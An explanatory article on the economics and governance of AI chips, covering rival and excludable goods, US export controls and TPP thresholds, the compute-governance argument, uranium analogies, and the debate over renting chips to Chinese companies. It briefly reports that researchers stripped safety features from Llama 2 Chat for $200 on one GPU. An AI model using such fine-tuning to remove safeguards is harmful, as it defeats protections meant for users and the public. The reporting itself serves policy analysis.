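# Rivalry and excludability of AI chips: why hardware can be withheld, and what renting changes

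## Rival goods, excludable goods and AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Economists would call it rival, because it can do only so much work in an hour and capacity taken by one user is unavailable to others. They would also call it excludable, because whoever holds the chip can refuse to let anyone else use it. Most machinery is both. Computer code and finished AI models are different, because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost, and the first copy works as well as before.

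This difference is why many people treat chips as the input to AI that governments can best control, and why the United States restricts sales of powerful chips to China. A company can also rent a chip and use it over a network without possessing it, and people disagree about whether renting weakens or strengthens the power to exclude.

### Two separate properties

A good is rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others at that time. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it too, but they can both enjoy the same Bruckner symphony. A good is excludable when someone can stop others from using it at reasonable cost. A landowner can fence off a field, but a resident who pays for a streetlight cannot keep the neighbours from seeing by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives these examples. Modern economists usually credit the idea of nonrival goods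 to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods that everyone enjoys in common because one person's consumption takes nothing from another's.

Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance, brought excludability into the theory. In a 1959 book he argued that markets fail to supply some services because nobody can keep non-payers from benefiting. In a 1969 paper he listed non-rivalry and non-excludability as distinct features that "need not coincide". Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* describes this as the first definition of public goods to use both criteria, although textbooks tend to cite Samuelson for it.

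Musgrave illustrated the difference between rivalry and excludability with two examples. An uncrowded bridge is nonrival, since one more crossing takes nothing from anyone, but its owner can exclude people by charging a toll. The nectar in an orchard is rival, since one beekeeper's bees leave less for the neighbours' bees, but keeping bees out would cost far more than it was worth.

Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good. Richard and Peggy Musgrave published them as a grid in a 1973 textbook, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added examples of each kind four years later.

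| | Rival | Nonrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good, e.g. a car | Club good, e.g. a swimming pool |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool good, e.g. fish stocks | Public good, e.g. national defence |

James Buchanan introduced the idea of a club good in 1965. Marciano (2021) explains in *James Buchanan* that the members of a club share the cost of a good and limit access to those who have paid. Buchanan wanted to show that people in small groups will often organise such goods themselves, whereas Samuelson and Musgrave expected them to withhold their contributions and leave the job to the state. Club goods also show that rivalry comes in degrees. Swimmers can share a pool without loss until it becomes crowded, after which each new member makes it worse for the rest.

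### Designs as nonrival goods

The two terms entered the economics of technology largely through Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which set out to explain growth driven by private firms that pay for research. Romer started from the observation that once a design exists, any number of factories can use it at no further design cost. He contrasted this with a person's ability to add, which is rival because the person cannot be in two places at once and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

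His example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no more engineering, since both factories can work from the same design. If the firm had put 20,000 hours into the design and got a 30-megabyte drive out of it, the two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage. Romer writes A for the nonrival inputs, X for the rival ones and F for output. For any multiple λ greater than 1:

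F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

The first line means that doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output. The second follows whenever more design work has any value, so if competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the revenue would pay for the factory and the workers but leave nothing for the engineers. Firms will therefore invest in designs only if they can prevent others from getting some of the benefit, and Romer concluded that technology is a nonrival but partly excludable good.

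Romer treats rivalry as a matter of technology alone, while excludability depends on both technology and the legal system. A law against copying can make program code excludable, and so can encryption. In *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, Romer (1990) holds that possession is enough to make a rival good, such as a car, excludable. A parking space at a shopping centre is just as rival, but policing it costs more than it is worth. Even the car is excludable only under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the economist Harold Demsetz, points out that cars would stop being excludable if locks became too expensive or the state gave up prosecuting theft. Similarly, the physical form of chips makes exclusion possible, but how far it succeeds depends on what the holder and the state are able and willing to do.

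### What an AI chip does, and three ways to use one

Training and running an AI model consist largely of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, over and over, an enormous number of times. An AI chip contains many units that do this calculation simultaneously, with fast memory close by. Nvidia's H200, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, is a widely used example. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and its memory as 141 gigabytes.

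Much of that memory goes to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make up the finished model. Developers store them as a file. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 50 billion weights needs 100 gigabytes and would fit on one H200. Larger models must be spread across several chips, and training a leading model takes a cluster, a group of chips networked fast enough to work together on one job. Clusters range from a handful of chips to many thousands.

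The most direct way to use a chip is to own it. The owner chooses where to house it, decides what software it runs, and pays for the electricity and cooling.

A company can rent chips instead of buying them. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a provider keeps the chips in its own data centre, and the customer connects over a network and runs its own software on them. Use is usually measured in chip-hours, so 100 chips used for ten hours come to 1,000 chip-hours. A renter can do nearly everything an owner can, including training a new model and keeping its weights after the rental ends. But the renter doesn't possess the chips, so the provider can end the session and leave the customer without hardware.

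The remaining option is to buy only a model's answers. The customer sends a question through an interface, and the company running the model sends back text, images or code. The customer does not receive the weights and usually does not know which chip ran the model. This gives the customer much less control than renting does, because the seller decides which model runs and can refuse individual requests.

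### Where chips, code and weights belong

These distinctions make it possible to place the main ingredients of AI in the grid.

| Item | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI chip | Yes | Yes, by its holder | Private |
| A chip-hour | Yes | Yes, by the provider | Private |
| Secret weights | No | Yes, while they stay secret | Club |
| Published weights | No | No | Public |
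| Published code | No | No | Public |

A chip and a chip-hour are both rival and excludable. A chip lasts for years and can change owners, whereas an unused chip-hour is lost. Several users can share a chip, but it is still rival because its capacity is finite.

Secret weights are an unusual club good because they never become crowded. A developer can load the same weights onto ten chips or ten thousand without any copy running worse. If customers find the service slow, the cause is a shortage of chips. An answer bought through an interface therefore combines nonrival weights with rival chip time.

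Published weights and published code are non-excludable in the sense that their author can no longer exclude users at reasonable cost. Authors can release either under a licence that forbids certain uses, and a court may enforce it. But publication gives up secrecy and encryption, so the author can rely only on the law and would have to enforce the licence against each user separately, often abroad and without knowing who has a copy.

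Nothing in the list is a common-pool good. A cluster whose operator never checked who was logging in would come close, since users would slow one another down and nobody would be kept out. The chip's design belongs with the secret weights, because any number of factories could work from the same drawings, and the designer relies on secrecy and patents to prevent that.

In a draft that Desmarais-Tremblay found among Samuelson's papers, Samuelson criticised Musgrave and argued that the important question was whether keeping a good from one person makes more of it available to others. It does with bread, because a loaf that one person does not eat can feed another. It does not with an uncrowded road, where a toll only deters journeys that would have taken nothing from anyone else. A chip is like bread, because if a seller turns away one buyer, another can have the chip and the world gets as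 much computing from it. Withholding a model's weights frees nothing for anyone else, so the world gets less use out of the model. Samuelson was concerned with economic efficiency, and a government that withholds a good for security reasons may accept this waste.

Theft shows most clearly how chips differ from weights. Suppose a thief takes 1,000 chips from a data centre. The owner no longer has them and loses up to 24,000 chip-hours a day. The thief gains at most the same amount, so the total supply of computing does not grow. If the police return the chips, the owner has them again and the thief no longer does.

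Now suppose the thief copies a weights file. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Two parties can now run the model instead of one, and a third copy would cost almost nothing. Seizing the thief's disk would not undo the theft, because nobody could be sure that it held the only stolen copy. But the thief still needs chips to run the model.

In the second case, the owner has lost the ability to exclude others, which can be worth a great deal. Romer cites two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont who threatened to reveal how it made Lycra and demanded $10 million. Du Pont could have gone on using its process even if they had revealed it. He also mentions a lawsuit over the alleged use of secrets from the chipmaker Intel, which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its processor designs and still had them.

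### Export controls and the measure of a chip

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on AI chips. It lists the controlled items, decides on licence applications and enforces the rules. Its main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers shipments of controlled items from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country.

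To decide which chips belong on the list, BIS relies chiefly on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add calculations per second, in trillions, over all the processing units on the chip. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each calculation as two operations. Speeds on manufacturers' datasheets generally include the doubling, so multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length gives the score. For the H200, Introl multiplies 989.5 by 16 to get 15,832. Including the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. If a chip does twice as many operations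 a second at 8 bits as at 16, its score is the same at both lengths.

The top category on the list covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H200's score. It also includes chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance is high enough for their size. The entry includes GPUs, neural processors and several other designs, so the type of processor makes little difference.

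TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance but not how fast it can move data in and out of memory, which can limit its speed in real use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) used both measures when it relaxed its policy on exports to China and Macau. BIS previously presumed it would refuse applications, but it now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the application meets further conditions. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800, is just below the first.

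Because chips are rival, their capacity can be added up. Licence applicants must state the total processing performance (TPP) of each item they want to export, summed over the chips in it, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. A server with eight H200s has a total TPP of 126,656. Model weights cannot be added up this way, since the same file can run on one machine or on thousands. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule controlling the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers had not released them, but it never enforced those controls.

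## The case that chips can be withheld when software cannot

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the explanation later writers usually cite for why chips are easier to control than software. They argue that governments can use computing power, or "compute", to observe, steer and restrain the development of AI. The 19 authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, a leading AI developer. In a summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that readers may suspect the OpenAI co-authors of favouring AI developers, and call this suspicion healthy.

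### From possession to refusal

To run a calculation on an AI chip, someone must either possess the chip or, more commonly, rent the right to use it from a provider that does. In both cases, their instructions reach the chip through network equipment that the chip's holder controls. The holder normally uses software access controls to refuse a user, but it could also cut the chip's power or network connection. A hacker may get in, but the holder can expel them once it notices the intrusion, which it can do by monitoring electricity and usage, for example. Sastry and colleagues conclude that holders can allocate chips to particular people and purposes, or withhold them.

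Once data and algorithms are published, by contrast, only the law can restrain people who have copies. The authors worry that legal restrictions would hold back law-abiding and domestic developers while others ignored the restrictions. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

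The authors add that a chip is rival, because it can do only a finite amount of work in a given time. Besides excludability, they list three properties that make compute governable: it can be detected, it can be quantified, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Their introduction describes data, algorithms and trained models as "inherently difficult to control", but they rate only algorithms as low in excludability. They rate data and trained models as medium, and compute as high. A developer can keep its weights secret, and they expected leading developers to share less about their algorithms too. Chips therefore differ most from software that has been published. The owner of secret software can refuse access much as a chip's holder can, and the main difference is what happens if someone gets access anyway.

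### What rivalry adds and what excludability adds

Sastry and colleagues discuss rivalry and excludability together, as the marks of a private good. The two properties do different work in the argument.

A good is excludable if someone can refuse others access to it. A rule against supplying a company has no effect unless somebody can turn the company away, and whoever holds a chip can do this. A government that does not hold the chips must exclude people indirectly, by ordering the holders to refuse them.

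Rivalry determines what a refusal, a theft or a seizure accomplishes. A government that directs chips to universities leaves fewer for others, and one that seizes chips gains the capacity that the previous holder loses. Owners tend to notice losses, because missing chips leave empty racks and unauthorised work slows their own jobs, although an intruder who uses only idle chips may go unnoticed for longer.

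Rivalry also makes imperfect exclusion worthwhile. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 chips on condition that none of them reaches a certain company, and smugglers deliver 2,000 to it anyway. Withholding the other 98% is still a considerable success, because the company must smuggle in another 2,000 chips to double its computing power. If the manufacturer had instead sent a program to 100,000 customers on the same condition, a single leak would give the company as many copies as it wanted. The condition would achieve almost nothing even if 98% of the customers kept to it.

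Neither rivalry nor excludability would be enough alone. Secret weights are excludable but not rival, so an owner who has refused everyone for years can still lose control of them in an afternoon if someone copies them. Processors in phones and gaming computers are rival, since each can do only so much work, but they belong to so many people that no government could get all the owners to refuse a particular user. Sastry and colleagues do not expect any single actor to control most of the computing in such devices, and they recommend leaving consumer hardware out of any controls. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. These chips are easier to withhold than phone processors, which are just as physical, partly because a fairly small number of organisations hold them in bulk.

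Even a rival and excludable good is hard to deny to a buyer who can go elsewhere. If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can still use another provider's chips, unless equivalent chips are scarce or the other holders also refuse. The argument therefore depends heavily on the small number of suppliers.

### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues support their case by comparing AI chips to uranium. Uranium ore is processed into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into either low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and their products have both safe and harmful uses. Governments have tracked uranium for decades with serial numbers, export controls and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency,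 and Sastry and colleagues suggest that similar records could track AI chips from the factory to the data centre. They think the nuclear system is probably part of the reason there has been no nuclear terrorism, but they note that North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illegal supply networks.

In one respect, chips look easier to control than equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, oversees trade in that equipment, and each item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

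The comparison fails in other respects, as those who make it point out. Uranium is radioactive, which helps border officials find it and inspectors identify it, but a crate of chips gives off no such signal. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that enrichment centrifuges scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Baker is also unsure whether inspecting AI hardware would be as affordable as inspecting nuclear sites, because there could be much more equipment to inspect.

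Strictly, the counterpart of a chip is the centrifuge that enriches uranium, not the uranium itself. Sastry and colleagues make this comparison in a footnote and liken a data centre to an enrichment plant, where data goes in and a trained model comes out. Enriched uranium is as rival as the centrifuge that made it, so inspectors can continue to count and guard it, but a trained model is nonrival. If its developer publishes the weights, other people can skip the expensive training that chip controls aim to prevent, though they still need some chips to run the model. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limitation and see no obvious nuclear parallel. Publishing a bomb design does less damage, because the reader would still have to obtain the fissile material.

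Some later proposals rely more heavily on the comparison. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They argue that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, just as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, and officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a lead author on the 2024 paper, proposes a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would keep the most advanced chips from countries that did not join.

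Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects the comparison between chips and uranium. The technology site dev.ua reports that he said in a podcast, "We're not enriching uranium," and added that China could eventually make such chips itself. He was answering Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who had likened selling advanced chips to China to supplying North Korea with nuclear weapons. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in the matter. The prospect of home production also doesn't distinguish chips from uranium, since several countries have learned to enrich uranium despite export controls. Controls on either can delay production without preventing it for ever. Amodei's case depends on that delay, since he puts China several years behind the United States in mass-producing chips, and he and Huang differ mainly over how much those years matter.

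*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many of them do not depend on a close likeness between the two technologies. One warning from that history is that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, seeing it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Countries shut out by a chip treaty could easily see it the same way.

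### The authors' own reservations

Sastry and colleagues expect chip controls to become less effective over time, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given result and better chips reduce the price of each operation. Heim and colleagues conclude that compute will become less excludable as the cost of a given capability falls. A provider could still withhold its newest chips from a customer, but this would matter less if the customer could do the same work with a few older ones.

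In response to this worry, the paper argues that the most capable models will still need the most compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. Exclusion would then determine who can work at the frontier, and everyone else would reach each level of capability later. The paper therefore suggests that controls may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does.

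Some dangerous systems may not need many chips, so withholding large clusters would not prevent them. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, around a hundredth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 required. Researchers needed only $200 and one GPU to remove the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published.

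Withholding chips also gives people a reason to look for ways around the controls. By early 2024 the authors could already point to smuggling, the use of chips the controls did not cover, and access through cloud providers. They warned that cutting China off would, in the longer run, strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would leave American officials with less to withhold. They also did not think every workable control was desirable, because central control over chips could help governments suppress dissent or help powerful companies turn regulation to their own advantage.

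### Restatements and disputes since 2025

Much of the later work repeats the claim in only a sentence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute necessary and excludable, but adds that the kinds of compute AI depends on could change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the same 2024 paper but leaves excludability off its list of useful properties. It also asks how many AI chips officials could not quickly locate and start monitoring. This matters for exclusion because a government cannot give orders to a chip holder it cannot find.

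Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also calls chips excludable, but because the state can restrict access to them through export controls and licensing, whereas the 2024 argument relied on the holder's power to disconnect a user. Ansari then finds the state poorly equipped to restrict access. Export controls depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent capacity or combining weaker chips, but the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

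Other researchers study training without a large cluster in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training spread over several clusters from training on machines that a community contributes. They think these methods could make AI development harder to detect and shut down, although export controls would remain relevant. Ansari cites their finding that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, and their doubt that such methods can keep up with the frontier. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) accepts that compute is excludable and tries to change this by dividing training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle. These methods increase the number of chip holders who would have to refuse access to withhold computing power, though each chip remains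 as rival as before.

The broadest objection is Mueller's (2024) argument in *Rethinking AI Governance* that AI is not a separate thing to govern. Mueller sees what people call AI as an outgrowth of ordinary computing, and argues that governing it would require control over chips, networks, data and software together. Mueller considers such plans either unworkable or dangerously centralising. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. It is a strong objection to any scheme to control all uses of AI, but a weaker one to controls on clusters of tens of thousands of AI chips, because ordinary computing does not need them. It remains weaker only while leading models continue to need such clusters.

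Other critics accept that chips can be withheld but question how useful this is. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that frontier AI requires frontier compute, but finds control over chips less suitable for domestic regulation. Governments have so far used it to deny AI to adversaries, while a domestic regulator usually wants companies to have chips and use them responsibly. Sastry and colleagues partly answer this objection by suggesting that providers could make large-scale access conditional, for instance on the results of an audit. But the same control lets providers turn away poor customers as well as dangerous ones. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which takes the perspective of those without chips, treats compute as the part of AI where shared ownership is furthest from reality.

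*Beyond Training* (2026) objects that compute governance in practice deals only with training. Developers can now get better results from a finished model by having it reason for longer or produce many answers to choose from, sometimes using about as much compute as a small training run. This undermines rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. If anything, it strengthens the case for withholding chips, because a user who wants the best answers needs more chip-hours.

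### What the argument takes for granted

The 2024 paper starts with one chip and its holder and draws conclusions about what governments can do. Those conclusions require several assumptions.

One assumption is that a chip cannot be shared widely. Finite throughput prevents two users from having the same computing power at once, but it does not determine how many users a chip can satisfy. If a few smuggled chips could each serve thousands of people well enough for their purposes, rivalry would offer much less protection than the example of the 2,000 chips suggests.

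The argument also depends on chip holders being known and following the rules. A smuggler can disconnect a chip as easily as a licensed provider, and will use that ability to keep inspectors out. Lawful providers are easier to find, but they earn money from every customer they accept, and Sastry and colleagues warn that this gives them an incentive to grant access too freely.

Finally, denying someone the hardware must also deny them its use. A company that US rules forbid to obtain advanced chips without a licence may be able to rent the same chips remotely from a provider in another country. The provider is technically able to refuse the company, but it may have no legal duty to do so and may not know who its customer is.

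## Three views of chip rental and of exclusion itself

For about four years after the United States first restricted exports of AI chips to China, Chinese companies could generally rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. Some researchers see renting as an opportunity, because a government can control a rented chip more closely than a sold one. Many American lawmakers see it as a loophole. Chip makers, foreign governments and some legal scholars have objections that apply to restrictions on both sales and rentals.

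### Renting as a stronger form of exclusion

In 2023 BIS asked for comments on how it should treat rented chips. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, replied that renting gives regulators a more precise and flexible tool than selling does. An export licence settles who first receives a chip. After that, officials can punish a buyer who breaks the terms, but they have no direct way to stop the buyer from reselling the chip or to change what it does. A provider supplies computing power only from moment to moment, so it can restrict a customer or shut it off at any stage. Condensed, their comparison looks like this:

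| What a government may want to control | Chip sold abroad | Chip rented out |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries have access | First destination only | Yes, if providers check their customers |
| Who uses the chip | Only at the point of sale | Possible, with repeated identity checks |
| What the chip is used for | No | Partly, judging by the volume of use |
| Changing the terms later | No | Yes, at any time |

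Heim and Egan add that mechanisms built into chips might one day change the answers for sold chips.

They also argue that officials who control chip sales have to refuse small orders as well as large ones. A few advanced chips would give a Chinese company little that it could not get at home, but a buyer can assemble many small purchases into a cluster. Chip-hours cannot be hoarded in this way, so a provider can let a customer run small jobs and refuse a very large one. The provider already counts chip-hours for billing.

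Heim and Egan wanted providers to check the identity of any customer whose use passed 10²⁶ operations, a threshold President Biden had set in an executive order two months earlier. They estimated that a training run of that size would occupy at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. That is about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $350 million at $5 an hour. Fewer than a dozen developers worked on anything like that scale, so almost no customers would be checked. Their earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), describes such a scheme at greater length and notes that Microsoft had already proposed something similar.

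Their comment recommends that providers refuse above-threshold computing only to organisations of particular concern, such as those on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that face extra export restrictions, rather than to every Chinese customer. They argued that a blanket ban would take business from American providers, encourage China to develop its own chips, and send customers to countries with looser rules. The United States could keep such a ban in reserve, they argued, because its developers would probably be the first to reach any dangerous capability, and Biden's order required them to report their safety tests, which would give officials some warning. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement that this part of the plan relied on.

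Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave BIS similar advice in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, which recommends against controls on American companies that rent computing to Chinese customers. CSET was more worried about Chinese providers with data centres outside China, and the October 2023 export rules already covered those.

Some supporters of this view want providers to police AI developers everywhere, including at home. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse them boarding, and to banks, which watch for money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify what customers told regulators, and restrict those who broke the rules. For example, a provider could refuse to run an unlicensed model or shut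 down one that had begun to spread like a computer worm. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this approach "more precise and adaptable" than controlling physical chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues also think providers would be cheaper to supervise than banks, because each provider serves many AI developers and few have enough chips for frontier work.

By 2025 some researchers were arguing that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them. In August of that year Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from selling China the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) objects that the deal gives up leverage, because chips, once sold, are "gone forever". Renting would earn money twice, when an American cloud company bought the chips and again when it rented them out. The provider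 could check customers for connections to the Chinese military, and customers would find it much harder to pass their access on to others. Each renewal would also give the United States a chance to negotiate, whereas a company that owns its chips replaces them only every three or four years.

Much of this work is a reply to the claim that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) concludes that sales are unlikely to create a lasting dependence. Hiscott (2025), in *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, likewise thinks the White House is wrong to expect hardware sales to create loyalty to American software. A renter is dependent even without such loyalty, because its provider can end the session.

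RAND's point about renewals holds only if the contracts are short. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. A customer with such a contract negotiates less often than a company that buys new chips every three or four years. The provider could still cut off the customer before the contract ends, but only by breaking the contract or invoking a law that overrides it.

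Another advantage of renting, according to Tan, is that American intelligence agencies might learn what Chinese developers are doing. US law lets the government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to. But Chinese companies know this too, and Tan thinks it is the most likely reason for them to rent in other countries, where Washington has less power to watch them or cut off their access.

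### Renting as a way round exclusion

In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said that America's adversaries must not dodge export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". He was introducing the Cloud Security Act with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, according to the news agency IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Tan reports that Mike Lawler, who sponsored a separate bill on remote access, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Supporters of Lawler's bill were mainly concerned about data centres outside China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies* quotes the claim that American chips there are fuelling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions.

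The United States restricts chip sales to keep computing power from certain companies, but it makes little difference to a company training a model whether the chips it uses are in Shanghai or rented in Jakarta. Either way, the company keeps the resulting weights. A provider that cuts off a customer after training ends prevents further work on its chips, but it cannot get the model back. The ability to cut off a renter at any time therefore matters most during the training run.

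Rentals can also weaken the controls on sales. Washington has used chip licences as a bargaining tool, including in talks over Chinese exports of rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and electronics. Tan points out that a licence to buy a fairly good chip is worth less to Beijing if Chinese companies can rent a better one abroad. People who want to restrict rentals also argue that American companies have spent billions of dollars developing frontier models, and that access to the same chips could help Chinese competitors catch up sooner and perhaps more cheaply.

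The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted much of this reasoning in November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that companies must not be able to get around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), which says that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He seems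 to have seen no need to distinguish remote access, the subject of the rule, from a sale.

Yet the United States has relaxed its controls on selling chips such as the H200 to China. Anyone persuaded by RAND's argument would think this backwards, since the government has approved sales of chips it cannot recall while tightening the rules on rented chips, which a provider could still switch off.

How much the loophole matters depends partly on the size of the rentals. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. He judges that this is enough to adjust an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. He accepts, though, that Southeast Asian rentals look substantial in total.

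The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because both need providers to know their customers. Heim and Egan also called Chinese access to rented chips a gap in the controls, and wanted providers to turn some customers away. The Cloud Security Act would let American providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, which existing law on customer records discourages them from doing. Moolenaar said he wanted them to verify their users' identities.

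Heim and Egan disagree with supporters of the loophole view about whether a provider should serve a Chinese company by default. Under Heim and Egan's scheme, it would do so unless the government had specific concerns about the company or had decided that the general risk had become too great. Supporters of the loophole view would generally require the company to have a licence first. Heim and Egan think it is safe to wait because a provider can act quickly. Their critics fear that the customer may already have a trained model by the time officials see the danger.

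The camps are also often talking about different providers. Heim and Egan wrote mainly about American companies, which must obey US government orders. Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent in third countries, but much less information about rentals inside the United States. American officials have less control over a Malaysian company that already has its chips, although they can threaten to withhold the next shipment. Renting could therefore strengthen exclusion in the United States but weaken it in Malaysia.

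That creates a problem for partial restrictions, because customers turned away in Malaysia could try to rent chips in Virginia. Tan therefore thinks it makes sense to deal with both together. BIS may not have the legal authority to do so, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends new legislation because the current controls do not clearly cover rented computing.

### Objections to exclusion itself

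Chip makers, other countries and privacy advocates all object to withholding chips, but for different reasons, and a policy that satisfies one may make matters worse for another.

The commercial objection is that customers who cannot get American chips will buy or build something else. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that China would do so, eventually weakening American leadership. Nvidia contends that wide access keeps foreign developers using American chips and software. The Trump administration has made a similar case for selling the H200. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), officials expect the sales to increase American chip makers' market share without giving up the country's lead in hardware. The Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* argues that lost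 sales could also reduce American research, since companies fund it from their worldwide revenue, but accepts narrow restrictions on the most sensitive technology.

Some people who argue along these lines want to keep the power to exclude but use it less. The RealClearMarkets opinion article *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient* (2025) compares access to chips with access to the dollar payment system. Either can reward cooperation or punish aggression, but only among people who still use it. Tan describes a similar worry that the United States can use cloud restrictions only once. If Chinese companies responded to a cut-off by moving permanently to other chips, a second cut-off would achieve nothing. Heim and Egan value renting because officials could adjust the restrictions as circumstances changed. Tan's worry complicates this, since a provider can restore a customer's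 access within minutes but the customer may not come back.

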